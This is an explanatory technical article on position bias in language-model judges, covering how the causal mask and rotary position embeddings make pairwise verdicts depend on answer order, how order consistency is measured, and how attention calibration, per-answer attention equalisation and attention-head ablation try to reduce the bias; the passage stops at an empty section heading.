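# Position-invariant attention for language-model judges

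## Why a judge's verdict can depend on answer order

A language-model judge is a large language model that compares or scores answers written by other models or by people. Developers use judges to rank models, build training data and supply feedback during training, because human graders cannot keep up with the volume. In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers and names the better one. Many judges change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. Researchers call this systematic effect position bias. Position-invariant attention is meant to reduce or remove this bias without retraining, by altering the model's computation while it runs (at inference time).

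### What a swap changes

A pairwise judging prompt contains instructions, a question, two answers and a request for a verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates swapping the order of the answers with an arithmetic problem, where one answer gives only the number and the other also shows the working.

| Part of the prompt | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
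| Prefix | Instructions to judge impartially; question: compute 1+...+100 | The same |
| First answer | X: 5050 | Y: (1+100)100/2 = 5050 |
| Second answer | Y: (1+100)100/2 = 5050 | X: 5050 |
| Suffix | Reply A if the first answer is better, B if the second is, C for a tie | The same |

The answers are the segments of this prompt, the blocks whose order should not matter. The prefix comes before them and the suffix after them. The judge then writes its verdict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Every generated token comes after the answers, so it behaves like part of the suffix.

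In the illustration, the judge replies B to both prompts. B is the worked answer in the original order and the bare number after the swap, so the judge chose a different answer when the order changed. A judge that consistently preferred the worked answer would have replied B to the first prompt and A to the second.

Swapping the answers also changes their labels. Answer X was labeled A and is now labeled B, so a judge that favors the letter A regardless of the answer's content would also change its verdict. This is called label bias. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separated it from position bias by changing only the labels in one test and only the order in another. Their judge was a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had already retrained for consistency. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, it picked the same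 answer in 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed and in 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another judging benchmark, changing the labels had a slightly larger effect than changing the order, with the judge picking the same answer in 62.8% and 66.9% of pairs respectively.

### Attention, the causal mask and position IDs

Inside the model a vector, which is a list of numbers, represents each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and attention is the step in each layer at which one token's vector takes in information from others. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design, gives the form that language models still use. Learned matrices turn the vector of token *i* into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key is a score for how much *j* matters to *i*. A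 function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for token *i* is the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

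Models that generate text add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Developers train these models to predict the next token, and without the mask the model could copy it. With the mask, the sums in the formula for token *i* run only over tokens up to *i*.

In a judge's prompt, the mask lets the second answer attend to the first but not the reverse. Suppose the prompt contains a prefix, answer X, answer Y and a suffix, in that order. The vectors for X contain no information about Y, while the vectors for Y can take in information from X in every layer. Swapping the answers reverses this. The suffix can attend to both answers in either order, but the vectors it attends to are different.

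Without the mask, the formula above ignores order altogether, because a sum comes out the same whichever term stands first. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give each word the same output. So each token also carries a position ID, normally its count from the start of the prompt, and a position encoding works that number into the scores. The most popular encoding is RoPE, short for rotary position embedding. It splits every query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the position ID. For one pair that turns by θ per token, with the query at position *m* and the key at position *n*, the contribution to the score is

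$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi+(m-n)\,\theta\big)$$

where φ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The absolute positions have dropped out. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) puts it in its summary of the method, position enters attention only in the relative form *m* − *n*.

In the invented prompt, the last suffix token has position ID 250. The last token of X is 100 places before it when X comes first and 20 places before it when X comes second. Suppose that the query and key point the same way in one pair of dimensions before rotation, and that this pair rotates by 0.01 radians per token. The cosine of the angle between them is then 0.54 at distance 100 and 0.98 at distance 20, so the same words in X get a higher score because they are nearer. If the pair rotates by 1 radian per token instead, the cosine falls from 0.86 at distance 100 to 0.41 at distance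 20, so being nearer lowers the score. Real models use many rotation speeds at once, and *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how unevenly dimensions respond to distance.

### The two routes by which order enters

Besides attention, a transformer layer contains the projections that produce queries, keys and values, a feed-forward network, and a normalisation step that rescales each vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that none of these can introduce position bias. Each applies the same weights to one token's vector at a time, with no access to the token's position.

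In a RoPE model, a token's vector at the first layer depends only on which token it is, so swapping the answers does not change their tokens' vectors. The projections therefore produce the same queries, keys and values. The outputs for the two orders first differ when attention applies the mask and the rotation. The feed-forward network receives vectors that already differ and may enlarge the difference. Older designs such as GPT-2 instead add a position vector to each token at the input, but order still affects the result only through the mask and the position encoding.

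If a repair changes only the mask or only the position IDs, the verdict can still depend on answer order through the other. A repair to only half of the layers is also incomplete, because the remaining layers can reintroduce the order.

### Earlier text, nearer text

The causal mask tends to favour text near the start of the prompt, and so the answer placed first. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over everything the mask allows, then after one layer the third token's vector is an equal mixture of all three. After two layers, the first token accounts for 61% of the mixture, the second for 28% and the third for 11%, because the second token's vector already included part of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, that the first token's share approaches one as layers accumulate. Their theorem concerns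 a simplified network, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks, so it shows a tendency but does not establish how any actual judge behaves.

RoPE biases attention towards nearer text. Wu and colleagues show that attention within one layer falls off gently with distance if a model relies mainly on the slowly rotating pairs, as earlier empirical work suggests models do. Over many layers, this decline and the mask together produce a curve that peaks at some middle distance, and the peak moves towards the start of the text as the network gets deeper. Consistent with this analysis, in small networks that they trained on a retrieval task, more layers strengthened the preference for early items and RoPE weakened it. When the correct item appeared only at the beginning or the end of the training sequences, the networks with RoPE learned to favour both ends.

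Wang and colleagues found evidence in a full-sized model too, although on question answering rather than judging. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which held the answer, and compared normal inference with a run in which the documents could not attend to one another. The causal mask mostly helped distant documents and RoPE mostly helped near ones, with an exception at the last position.

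Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each input position contributes to the next-word predictions of four models. They found that the influence of recent words grew with depth, while the influence of early words was small and faded. This conflicts with the theoretical picture. The task may explain part of the disagreement, since the next word in a sentence usually depends on the one before it. The measure may explain another part, since they traced contributions to the prediction rather than the flow of attention. Neither result settles which position a judge will favor when its prompt contains two long answers, so the judge itself has to be tested.

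### Scoring a judge on both orders

The test is to run every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose that for 100 pairs someone knows which answer is better, and a judge without a tie option gives these results:

| Better answer placed first | Better answer placed second | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

The judge's accuracy is 80% when the better answer comes first and 65% when it comes second, for a mean of 72.5%. Its order consistency, the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer in both orders, is 75%, made up of the 60 pairs it gets right in both orders and the 15 it gets wrong in both. Its consistent accuracy, the share on which it picks the better answer in both orders, is 60%. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists order consistency as "position consistency" and its complement, here 25%, as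 "conflict rate".

When a judge's verdict on a pair flips with the order, it is correct in exactly one of the two orders, so mean accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus half the share of flips, here 60 + 12.5 = 72.5%. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions widely used for testing judges, Zheng and colleagues measured an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 59.6% accuracy, 25.2% order consistency and 22.2% consistent accuracy. The winner depended on the order in about three out of four pairs, and by the same formula those flips contributed about 37 of the 59.6 points, so the judge was less usable than its accuracy suggests.

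High consistency does not prove quality either. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on order consistency and could be wrong about every pair.

If the judge in the example became perfectly consistent, keeping its 75 stable verdicts and settling each of the other 25 pairs one way or the other, its accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, with all 25 settled wrongly, to 85%, with all 25 settled correctly. Settling them by coin toss would give 72.5% on average, the same as its original accuracy. The example suggests a result in the upper half of that range, because 20 of the flips favour the first answer and only five favour the second, so some of the error is a consistent bias that a correction might cancel. The obvious way to attempt this from outside the model is swap-and-average, which runs the judge a second time with the answers swapped and combines the results.

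A judge is order-invariant if its construction guarantees the same output for every order of the answers. For two answers, its output on prefix, X, Y and suffix must equal its output on prefix, Y, X and suffix. "Output" must mean the chosen answer, not a letter tied to a position, so any label must move with its answer. This guarantee covers every possible pair, whereas the scores above, even 100% on order consistency, describe only the pairs in a test set.

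### How large the effect is in practice

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in all the judges it examined, most of which favoured the answer shown first.

Shi and colleagues later ran the test on a much larger scale, with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and over 150,000 evaluations. They took questions from MT-Bench, which has eight kinds of task, and from DevBench, a software-development benchmark whose tasks they divided into 14 kinds. About 40 models wrote the answers. Each judge compared every answer with a fixed baseline, which was the output of an older model, Vicuna-13B, on MT-Bench and a human's work on DevBench. It judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,800 judgments on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench.

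Researchers first tested whether the judges were simply erratic by giving each one a sample of identical prompts three times, at a sampling temperature that lets replies vary. Most judges gave the same reply in more than 85% of cases, and the most capable did so in more than 95%. Verdicts changed far more often when the answers were swapped. Average order consistency, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the same winner in both orders, ranged on MT-Bench from 0.57 for Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. On DevBench, it ranged from 0.23 for Claude-3-Haiku to 0.89 for Llama-3.3-70B, excluding one judge that failed to return usable verdicts. Claude-3-Haiku gave the same reply to the same DevBench prompt 90% of the time, but changed its winner in 77% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

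The judges were much less consistent in the direction of their bias than in having one. Eleven of the 15 leaned towards the second answer on MT-Bench, which is the reverse of the 2023 finding, though several leaned only slightly. GPT-4 leaned a little towards the second answer there and towards the first on DevBench. A fixed correction that subtracts the advantage of first place would therefore have to be estimated separately for each judge and each kind of task.

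Shi and colleagues found that length explained little about when verdicts flipped. The gap in quality between the answers explained more, and close pairs flipped most. That effect is plausible, but their measure exaggerates it. They inferred quality from the judges' own win rates and counted an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so a judge that flips often makes any two models look evenly matched. The judges they tested are now old, but the problem persists. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found severe position bias in two judges in production use that were otherwise highly repeatable.

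### Reducing the bias or ruling it out

Some methods of changing attention reduce the effect of answer order but leave open both routes by which order can affect the verdict. Such methods include rescaling the attention that a position attracts and disabling the attention heads that seem to carry the bias. A method of this kind may raise order consistency from 75% to 90% on one benchmark and by less on the next, so the remaining bias has to be measured each time.

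Other methods rebuild the mask and the position IDs so that the model does the same computation for both orders in every layer. Wang and colleagues use the word "eliminate" only for these methods and call the others mitigation. If the method is sound and the software implements it exactly, swapping the answers cannot change the verdict. But the model then runs with a mask or position IDs that it was not trained on, and it may get wrong some of the 60 verdicts it used to get right in both orders.

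## Rescaling attention to cancel the effect of position

If a judge attends more to whichever answer comes first, one possible fix is attention calibration. It estimates how much attention a slot (a place in the prompt for a document or an answer) attracts regardless of its content, and subtracts that amount at inference time.

"Calibration" can also mean adjusting the scores or verdicts a judge has already produced, as in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) and *DIAL* (2026). Those methods do not change the model's attention. Attention calibration comes from question answering and document search, and the measurements in this section come from those tasks, not from judging.

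### Estimating the pull of a slot

Language models often answer a question less well when the relevant document is in the middle of a long prompt. To find out why, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, gave the open chat model Vicuna-7B a question and 20 documents, only one of which, the gold document, contained the answer. For each document, they averaged the attention weights on its tokens across all layers and heads when the model predicted its next token. Documents near the start and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled the documents' order.

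The model also tended to use the documents that received more attention. For questions it answered wrongly when the gold document was in tenth place, the researchers identified the document whose wording the reply most resembled. In 74% of cases, that document was in the half that had received more attention.

They reasoned that attention rises with a document's relevance and with the pull of its slot. If so, a slot that attracts more attention than another for one document should do so for every document. Likewise, a document that attracts more attention than another in one slot should do so in every slot. On 100 questions, the prediction about slots held in 83% of comparisons and the prediction about documents in 72%, where chance would give about 50%. They then assumed the simplest form, a sum:

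$$\mathrm{Attn}(x,k)=\mathrm{rel}(x)+\mathrm{bias}(k)+\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is a document, *k* is its slot and ε is noise. To estimate the bias, the method puts the same dummy document in each slot in turn. The dummy's relevance is constant, so any change in the attention it receives comes from the slot. Subtracting the dummy's equation from the document's, and ignoring the noise, gives

$$\mathrm{rel}(x)=\mathrm{Attn}(x,k)-\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{dummy},k)+\mathrm{rel}(\mathrm{dummy})$$

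The last term is the same for every document, so it drops out of any comparison, leaving the calibrated attention. Hsieh and colleagues used it to rank 20 documents with the gold document in the middle. The gold document ranked in the top three for 68% of questions, compared with 21% when they ranked by raw attention. The model's attention therefore contained a good deal of information about relevance that the documents' positions had obscured.

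### Redistributing attention during generation

Ranking documents does not change what the model writes. For that, the method has to put the corrected attention back into the model. It multiplies the weight on each token *i* of document *k* by a factor that depends on the document:

$$a^{\mathrm{cal}}_{k,i}=\frac{\alpha_k}{\mathrm{Attn}(x_k,k)}\,a_{k,i}\,C,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{rel}(x_k)/t)}{\sum_m \exp(\mathrm{rel}(x_m)/t)}$$

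The constant *C* keeps the total attention on the documents unchanged. The temperature *t* controls how unevenly the method divides that attention, and a low temperature gives most of it to the document with the highest calibrated attention. Hsieh and colleagues applied the correction to every head in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, because changing early layers could make generation unstable.

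Suppose a judge compares two answers of equal length. As it produces its verdict, it gives 0.30 of its attention to answer X in the first slot, 0.24 to answer Y in the second, and the rest to the prefix and suffix. A dummy answer would receive 0.22 in the first slot and 0.14 in the second. With a temperature of 0.02, the calculation is as follows.

| | X, in the first slot | Y, in the second slot |
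|---|---|---|
| Attention received | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Attention to a dummy in the same slot | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Share α | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Attention after rescaling | 0.15 | 0.39 |

X received more attention than Y, but only because of its slot. After the subtraction, Y has the higher relevance. The method then multiplies every weight on X by about 0.48 and every weight on Y by about 1.65.

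If the additive model is exactly right, swapping the answers does not change these shares. Y would receive 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32 in the first slot, and X would receive 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22 in the second. Subtracting the dummy values again gives 0.10 for Y and 0.08 for X.

The example also shows why a formula for question answering may work poorly for a judge. A small lead in calibrated attention became a share of 73%, and at a temperature of 0.01 it would become 88%. Exaggerating a small lead does little harm when one document holds the answer and the others are distractions, but a judge has to read both answers. Attention does not measure quality either, since a judge might attend closely to an answer because it contains a mistake. And because the formula sets the average attention per token, an answer twice as long still gets twice the total attention when the shares are equal.

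### Results in question answering

Hsieh and colleagues tested the correction on Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B with two sets of questions. NaturalQuestions uses passages from Wikipedia, and SynthWiki uses articles that GPT-4 wrote about fictional people. With 20 documents, accuracy without and with calibration was as follows (in per cent).

| Questions and model | Gold document first | Gold document 10th | Gold document last |
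|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, Vicuna | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| NaturalQuestions, Tulu | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| SynthWiki, Tulu | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Calibration raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points when the gold document was in the middle, including in a second set of runs with 10 documents. It reduced accuracy in only two cases, both with Vicuna on NaturalQuestions when the gold document came first.

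Despite these gains, accuracy still depended heavily on position. For Tulu on SynthWiki, the gap between the best and worst positions narrowed from 35 points to 21. For Vicuna on the same questions, it widened slightly, from 16.6 points to 17.6, because calibration helped most at the end, where the model was already strongest. The method's most dependable gains were in the middle positions, which a pairwise judge doesn't have. At the first and last positions, the effect ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 14.9.

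### Whether the slot effect is a sum

Subtracting a dummy document's attention is only correct if position adds a fixed amount of attention. To check this, Hsieh and colleagues measured the difference in attention between two documents when each was placed in the same slot, then compared it with the difference in another slot. If position is additive, the two differences should match apart from noise. Across pairs of documents, their rank correlation was 0.76, which the researchers considered good enough for such a simple model. A log-linear model, in which position multiplies attention instead of adding to it, gave a correlation of 0.75.

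So the test barely separates the two models. A rank correlation is also a weak check on a subtraction, because it measures only whether the differences keep their order, not whether they keep their size.

The choice between subtracting and dividing matters in the judging example. If position multiplies attention, the first slot attracts 0.22/0.14, or about 1.57 times, as much attention as the second for any answer, and dividing by the dummy values is the right correction. After a swap, Y would receive 0.38 in the first slot and X 0.19 in the second. Subtracting the dummy values would leave 0.16 for Y and 0.05 for X, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 in the original order. Y's share of the redistributed attention would rise from 73% to more than 99% only because the answers changed places.

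Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tried both subtraction and division. Their method estimates the pull of each position from the documents in the prompt that receive little attention, then reorders the documents by corrected attention before the model answers. For LLaMA-2-7B-32K they chose subtraction, and accuracy on SynthWiki was 94.8% with or without the correction. For YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k, which strongly favours text near the end, they chose division, and accuracy rose from 47.2% to 55.8%. Five rounds of sorting by uncorrected attention reached 70.7%. The evidence is weak, since the researchers picked the settings on the same questions they report, and an automated research system ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. But the results give no reason to expect one form of correction to suit every model.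 Their way of estimating the pull would not work for a judge, because it needs many irrelevant documents and a judge has only two answers.

The bias toward a slot may also depend on what the other slots contain. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) studies models that pick one image from several, and it estimates a separate pattern of bias for each position of the correct image. If judges behave similarly, a single fixed correction per slot won't be right for every pair of answers.

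### Subtracting attention under an empty question

Instead of replacing the document with a dummy, a calibration method can replace the question. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, did this to sort search results. Their prompt puts the documents first and the query last. The score of a document is the attention its tokens receive from the query, minus the attention they receive when the query is just "N/A":

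$$S(d)=\sum_{j\in d}\left[s_j(\text{query})-s_j(\text{N/A})\right]$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention on token *j*, averaged over the query's tokens and summed over all layers and heads. The method also discards tokens with abnormally negative scores.

This baseline uses the real documents in their real slots, so it does not assume that a slot affects attention to every text equally. It also removes attention that the model gives to punctuation and titles regardless of the query. The extra run adds about 30% to the computation, because the documents come before the query and the model can reuse its work on them. With Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the calibration step lowered ranking quality from 76.1 to 71.3 out of 100 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 38.1 to 28.8 on financial questions.

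The order of the documents still affected the score after calibration. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, the same model scored 66.8 when Chen and colleagues listed the documents in the search engine's order and 72.8 when they reversed it.

Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) tested order dependence directly in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* by scoring the same documents in five orders, with three models and 80 queries from each of two collections. They compared the scores from the default order with those from each shuffled order using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order makes no difference to the ranking. Calibration raised τ from 0.18–0.29, depending on the model and the collection, to 0.30–0.49, so it reduced order dependence but left much of it in place.

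They also found that subtracting the attention measured with an empty query ("N/A") can remove too much. Their prompts placed instructions next to the query, and the "N/A" run kept those instructions. On InstructIR, where each query comes with a long description of the user, the instructions alone directed attention to relevant documents, so the subtraction cancelled part of what the ranking needed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.68 out of 1 without calibration and 0.23 with it. With calibration, the score rose to 0.81 when the researchers also removed the instructions from the "N/A" run.

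A judge's prompt carries the same risk because its instructions often include the criteria for a good answer. If those criteria remain in the baseline run, the subtraction may remove attention that reflects quality. Many judging prompts also put the question before the answers, so replacing the question changes the vectors of every answer token. The model would then have to process the answers again, and the 30% figure would no longer apply.

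Chen and colleagues' method also differs from Hsieh and colleagues' because it ranks by the attention weights without changing what the model generates. To use it for judging, one would have to either treat the attention scores as the verdict, which assumes that attention tracks quality, or feed the corrected weights back into the model.

### Giving each stretch of text equal attention

If every part of a text should get the same attention, there is no need to estimate the effect of position. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search. In the model it corrects, the vector of a special token at the start represents the whole text, and that token attends too much to early passages. As a result, the first of several articles on a newspaper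 page can dominate the page's vector.

Their method divides the text into baskets of, for example, 128 tokens and gives each basket the same total attention. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, write the new weight for token *k* in basket *b* as

$$a_k^{\mathrm{cal}}=\frac{a_k}{\sum_{j\in b}a_j}\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of baskets. Tokens keep their relative weights within a basket. Only the special token's attention changes, and the method needs two runs of the model however many segments the text has.

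Schuhmacher and colleagues found that the correction greatly reduced the advantage of the first segment. It also exposed the model's preference for English, which that advantage had offset in documents that began in German and continued in English. After the correction, the later English segments in these documents influenced the vector more than the German opening did. Correcting for position in a judge could likewise make another bias, such as one towards longer answers, more visible.

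Full equalisation can overcorrect. Michail and colleagues measured how well search worked when the relevant text was at the beginning, middle or end of a passage. For the model bge-m3, the scores were 88.8, 78.4 and 71.9 without calibration. Fully equalising attention in the last half of the layers changed them to 75.4, 79.6 and 76.7, so the score fell more for the beginning than it rose for the end. Averaging the original and equalised weights gave 86.4, 80.3 and 75.2, which kept most of the original performance but left a larger positional gap than full equalisation did.

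A judge could use one basket per answer. In the worked example, X and Y would each receive 0.27 in both orders, without a dummy or an assumption about how position affects attention. This seems to suit judging better than dividing attention by relevance, because the judge should read both answers. With baskets of fixed length, an answer that fills four baskets would receive four times the attention of an answer that fills one.

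### Why a swap can still change the verdict

Even equal shares of attention in both orders do not make the judge order-invariant. Let $v_X$ be the average value vector that the verdict token takes from X when X comes first, and $v_{X|Y}$ the one it takes when X follows Y. If the two answers receive fixed shares $w_X$ and $w_Y$, their contribution to the verdict token is

$$w_Xv_X+w_Yv_{Y|X}\quad\text{in one order, and}\quad w_Xv_{X|Y}+w_Yv_Y\quad\text{in the other.}$$

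Rescaling makes the attention shares match, but the vectors still differ because it cannot undo the causal mask's one-way flow of information. The mask gives an earlier token's attention to a later token a weight of zero, which no scaling factor can change.

The effect of RoPE also remains, because all the rescaling formulas preserve the relative weights of the words inside an answer, and those weights depend on the answer's distance from the verdict token. In Hsieh and colleagues' procedure, the first 16 layers run without correction, so the vectors already depend on the order of the answers when the correction begins.

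No published work appears to have tested dummy subtraction, empty-question calibration or basket equalisation on a pairwise judge, so it is unknown whether the gains transfer. The closest evidence from judges is in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which reports that disabling a few attention heads, a blunter change, reduces position bias.

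## Disabling the attention heads that carry position bias

A judge with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 heads, and some contribute much more to position bias than others. Disabling the heads that contribute most requires no dummy documents and no extra runs when the judge is in use. Unlike attention calibration, this method has been tested on pairwise judges.

### What removing a head does

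Each head computes its own weighted average of the value vectors. An output matrix $W_O$ converts that average to the size of the token's vector, and the layer adds the results from all its heads to the vector:

$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_{h} W_O^{(h)}\,o_i^{(h)}$$

*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to examine each head's contribution separately. Ablating a head means deleting its term, usually by setting $o^{(h)}$ to zero. Some researchers instead replace the head's output with its average over many prompts, and *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) uses both versions. The other heads in the layer still produce the same output, but every later layer receives a different vector and may behave differently.

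The ablation has to cover the whole reply. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, found that zeroing heads only at the last prompt token removed almost none of the bias, so he also zeroed them at every generated token.

Ablating a head removes everything it does, so if a head that favours the first answer also helps the judge spot errors, the judge loses that help too.

### Ranking heads by what happens without them

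To find the heads that matter, researchers can disable each one in turn and see how the verdict changes. Suppose a judge picks the first answer with probability 0.80 when X comes first and 0.45 when Y comes first. The log-odds of picking the first answer, written *z*, are 1.39 and −0.20. Without position bias, swapping the answers would only reverse the sign of *z*, so half the sum of the two values measures the bias:

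$$b=\tfrac12\big[z(X,Y)+z(Y,X)\big]=\tfrac12(1.39-0.20)\approx 0.59$$

Suppose that disabling one head changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.35. The log-odds become 1.10 and −0.62, and *b* falls to 0.24, a reduction of about 60%. The judge's preference for X, which is half the difference between the two log-odds, rises slightly from 0.79 to 0.86. The head's score is the average change in *b* over many pairs. Scoring 1,024 heads on 100 pairs in both orders takes about 205,000 runs, but this is done only once per judge.

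The sign of the change matters as well as its size. *Beyond Scores* (2026) applies the procedure to judges that rate one summary at a time. It zeroes each of 1,024 heads while the judge reads a corrupted input, and measures how much of the original rating returns:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{X_{\text{ablated}}-X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}}-X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If the rating is 4 for the clean input, 2 for the corrupted one and 3 after the ablation, the effect is 0.5. Some heads have negative effects, which means that removing them makes the error worse. A pairwise judge could likewise have heads that counteract its position bias.

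### Results from 41 judges

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the largest test of head ablation on judges, covering 41 open-weight models, including general chat models and models built for judging. The results do not cover the largest judges, because models with 70 billion parameters or more exceeded their memory budget.

Disabling the top-ranked heads reduced the position-bias gap by 33–54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the gap by 51% on other benchmarks. This suggests that a developer would not need to repeat the search for every kind of question, though they would for each new judge.

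Mukherjee and Sitaram do not give the formula for the gap, the number of heads they removed or the judges' accuracy afterwards. The formula matters because some measures of bias can improve while the judge becomes less consistent. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the judge was right on 80 when the better answer came first and on 65 when it came second. If the gap is the difference between these figures, it is 15 points. It also equals the difference between the 20 pairs in which the judge always chose the first answer and the five in which it always chose the second. Here are two ways to reduce that gap by 40%:

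| | Always chose first | Always chose second | Gap | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Fewer verdicts for the first answer | 14 | 5 | 9 | 81% |
| More verdicts for the second answer | 20 | 11 | 9 | 69% |

The published reduction in bias therefore does not show how many verdicts stopped depending on order. A smaller bias also does not guarantee better verdicts, since averaging the two orders lowered these judges' agreement with human labels on one adversarial benchmark.

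### Why attribution finds the wrong heads

A cheaper way to rank heads is direct logit attribution, which needs no ablation. The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that word. Since each head adds a term to the final vector, one can calculate how much that term favours one verdict over the other:

$$c_h=(u_{\text{first}}-u_{\text{second}})\cdot W_O^{(h)}o^{(h)}$$

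The two *u* vectors correspond to the words for the two verdicts, and the formula leaves out the model's final normalisation step. One run gives the scores for all heads.

Attribution measures only what a head adds directly to the verdict, leaving out the effect of its output on later layers. Suppose a head in layer 10 adds 0.2 to the log-odds directly and another 0.9 through later layers, while a head in layer 30 adds 0.5 directly and has no other effect. Attribution ranks the layer-30 head first, but removing the layer-10 head changes the log-odds more than twice as much.

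Mukherjee and Sitaram found that attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of removing components across the 41 judges, and the correlation was below 0.5 for 95% of them. Attribution peaked at layer 30 and causal effects at layer 18, because 82% of the biased effect was indirect. Reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict, gave a similar correlation of 0.32. An earlier analysis of those models had suggested about 0.97, but a check with random heads showed that this was an artifact.

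Early work on removing biased heads relied on attribution. *Anchored Answers* (2024) traced GPT-2's tendency to choose option "A" in multiple-choice questions to a few heads, including two in layers 8 and 10 of the smallest version. In all four sizes of GPT-2, these heads were close to the final layer, where attribution would be expected to find them.

Zhou and colleagues went further and removed the heads they identified. They projected each head's output onto the words for the possible labels and looked for heads that favoured one label by nearly the same amount whatever the input. In Llama-2-7B, they found a head that favoured the first option in multiple-choice questions even after they reordered the options. Another head, in layer 16, always attended most to the last example in the prompt. They used 20 examples per class to set the selection thresholds, then masked the chosen heads along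 with biased parts of the feed-forward networks.

Across 12 classification and multiple-choice datasets, masking both the heads and the feed-forward parts raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 70.5%. Masking only the heads gave 69.7%, and masking only the feed-forward parts gave 68.4%. Removing heads chosen by attribution can therefore be useful. But these tests did not involve judging, and a gain in accuracy does not show how often a model would choose the same answer in both orders.

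### Bias that passes through the feed-forward networks

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that feed-forward networks carried more of the indirect effect than attention did, with shares of 0.63 and 0.39. The shares were calculated separately, so they need not add up to one. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also places the part of judging that different tasks share in the feed-forward networks of the middle and later layers.

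Attention introduces position bias, and feed-forward networks can only pass it on or enlarge it. How this affects a repair depends on how much of the attention the repair covers.

If a repair changes only some heads, the other heads' outputs still differ between the two orders, and the feed-forward networks can amplify those differences. This may be why about half or more of the gap remained after head ablation. A repair that makes attention treat both orders identically in every layer leaves the feed-forward networks no difference to amplify, so they need no separate correction.

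The depth at which heads are disabled also matters. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each prompt in both orders and copied the verdict token's vector from one run into the other at ten depths. In the median judge, the verdict first changed reliably when they copied the vector 58% of the way through the network. This estimate is rough, since it rests on 8 to 12 pairs per judge, but it suggests that by then the verdict token already holds enough order-dependent information to decide the outcome. Disabling later heads cannot prevent that information from reaching the token, although it might offset some of its effect.

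### Random heads and broken replies

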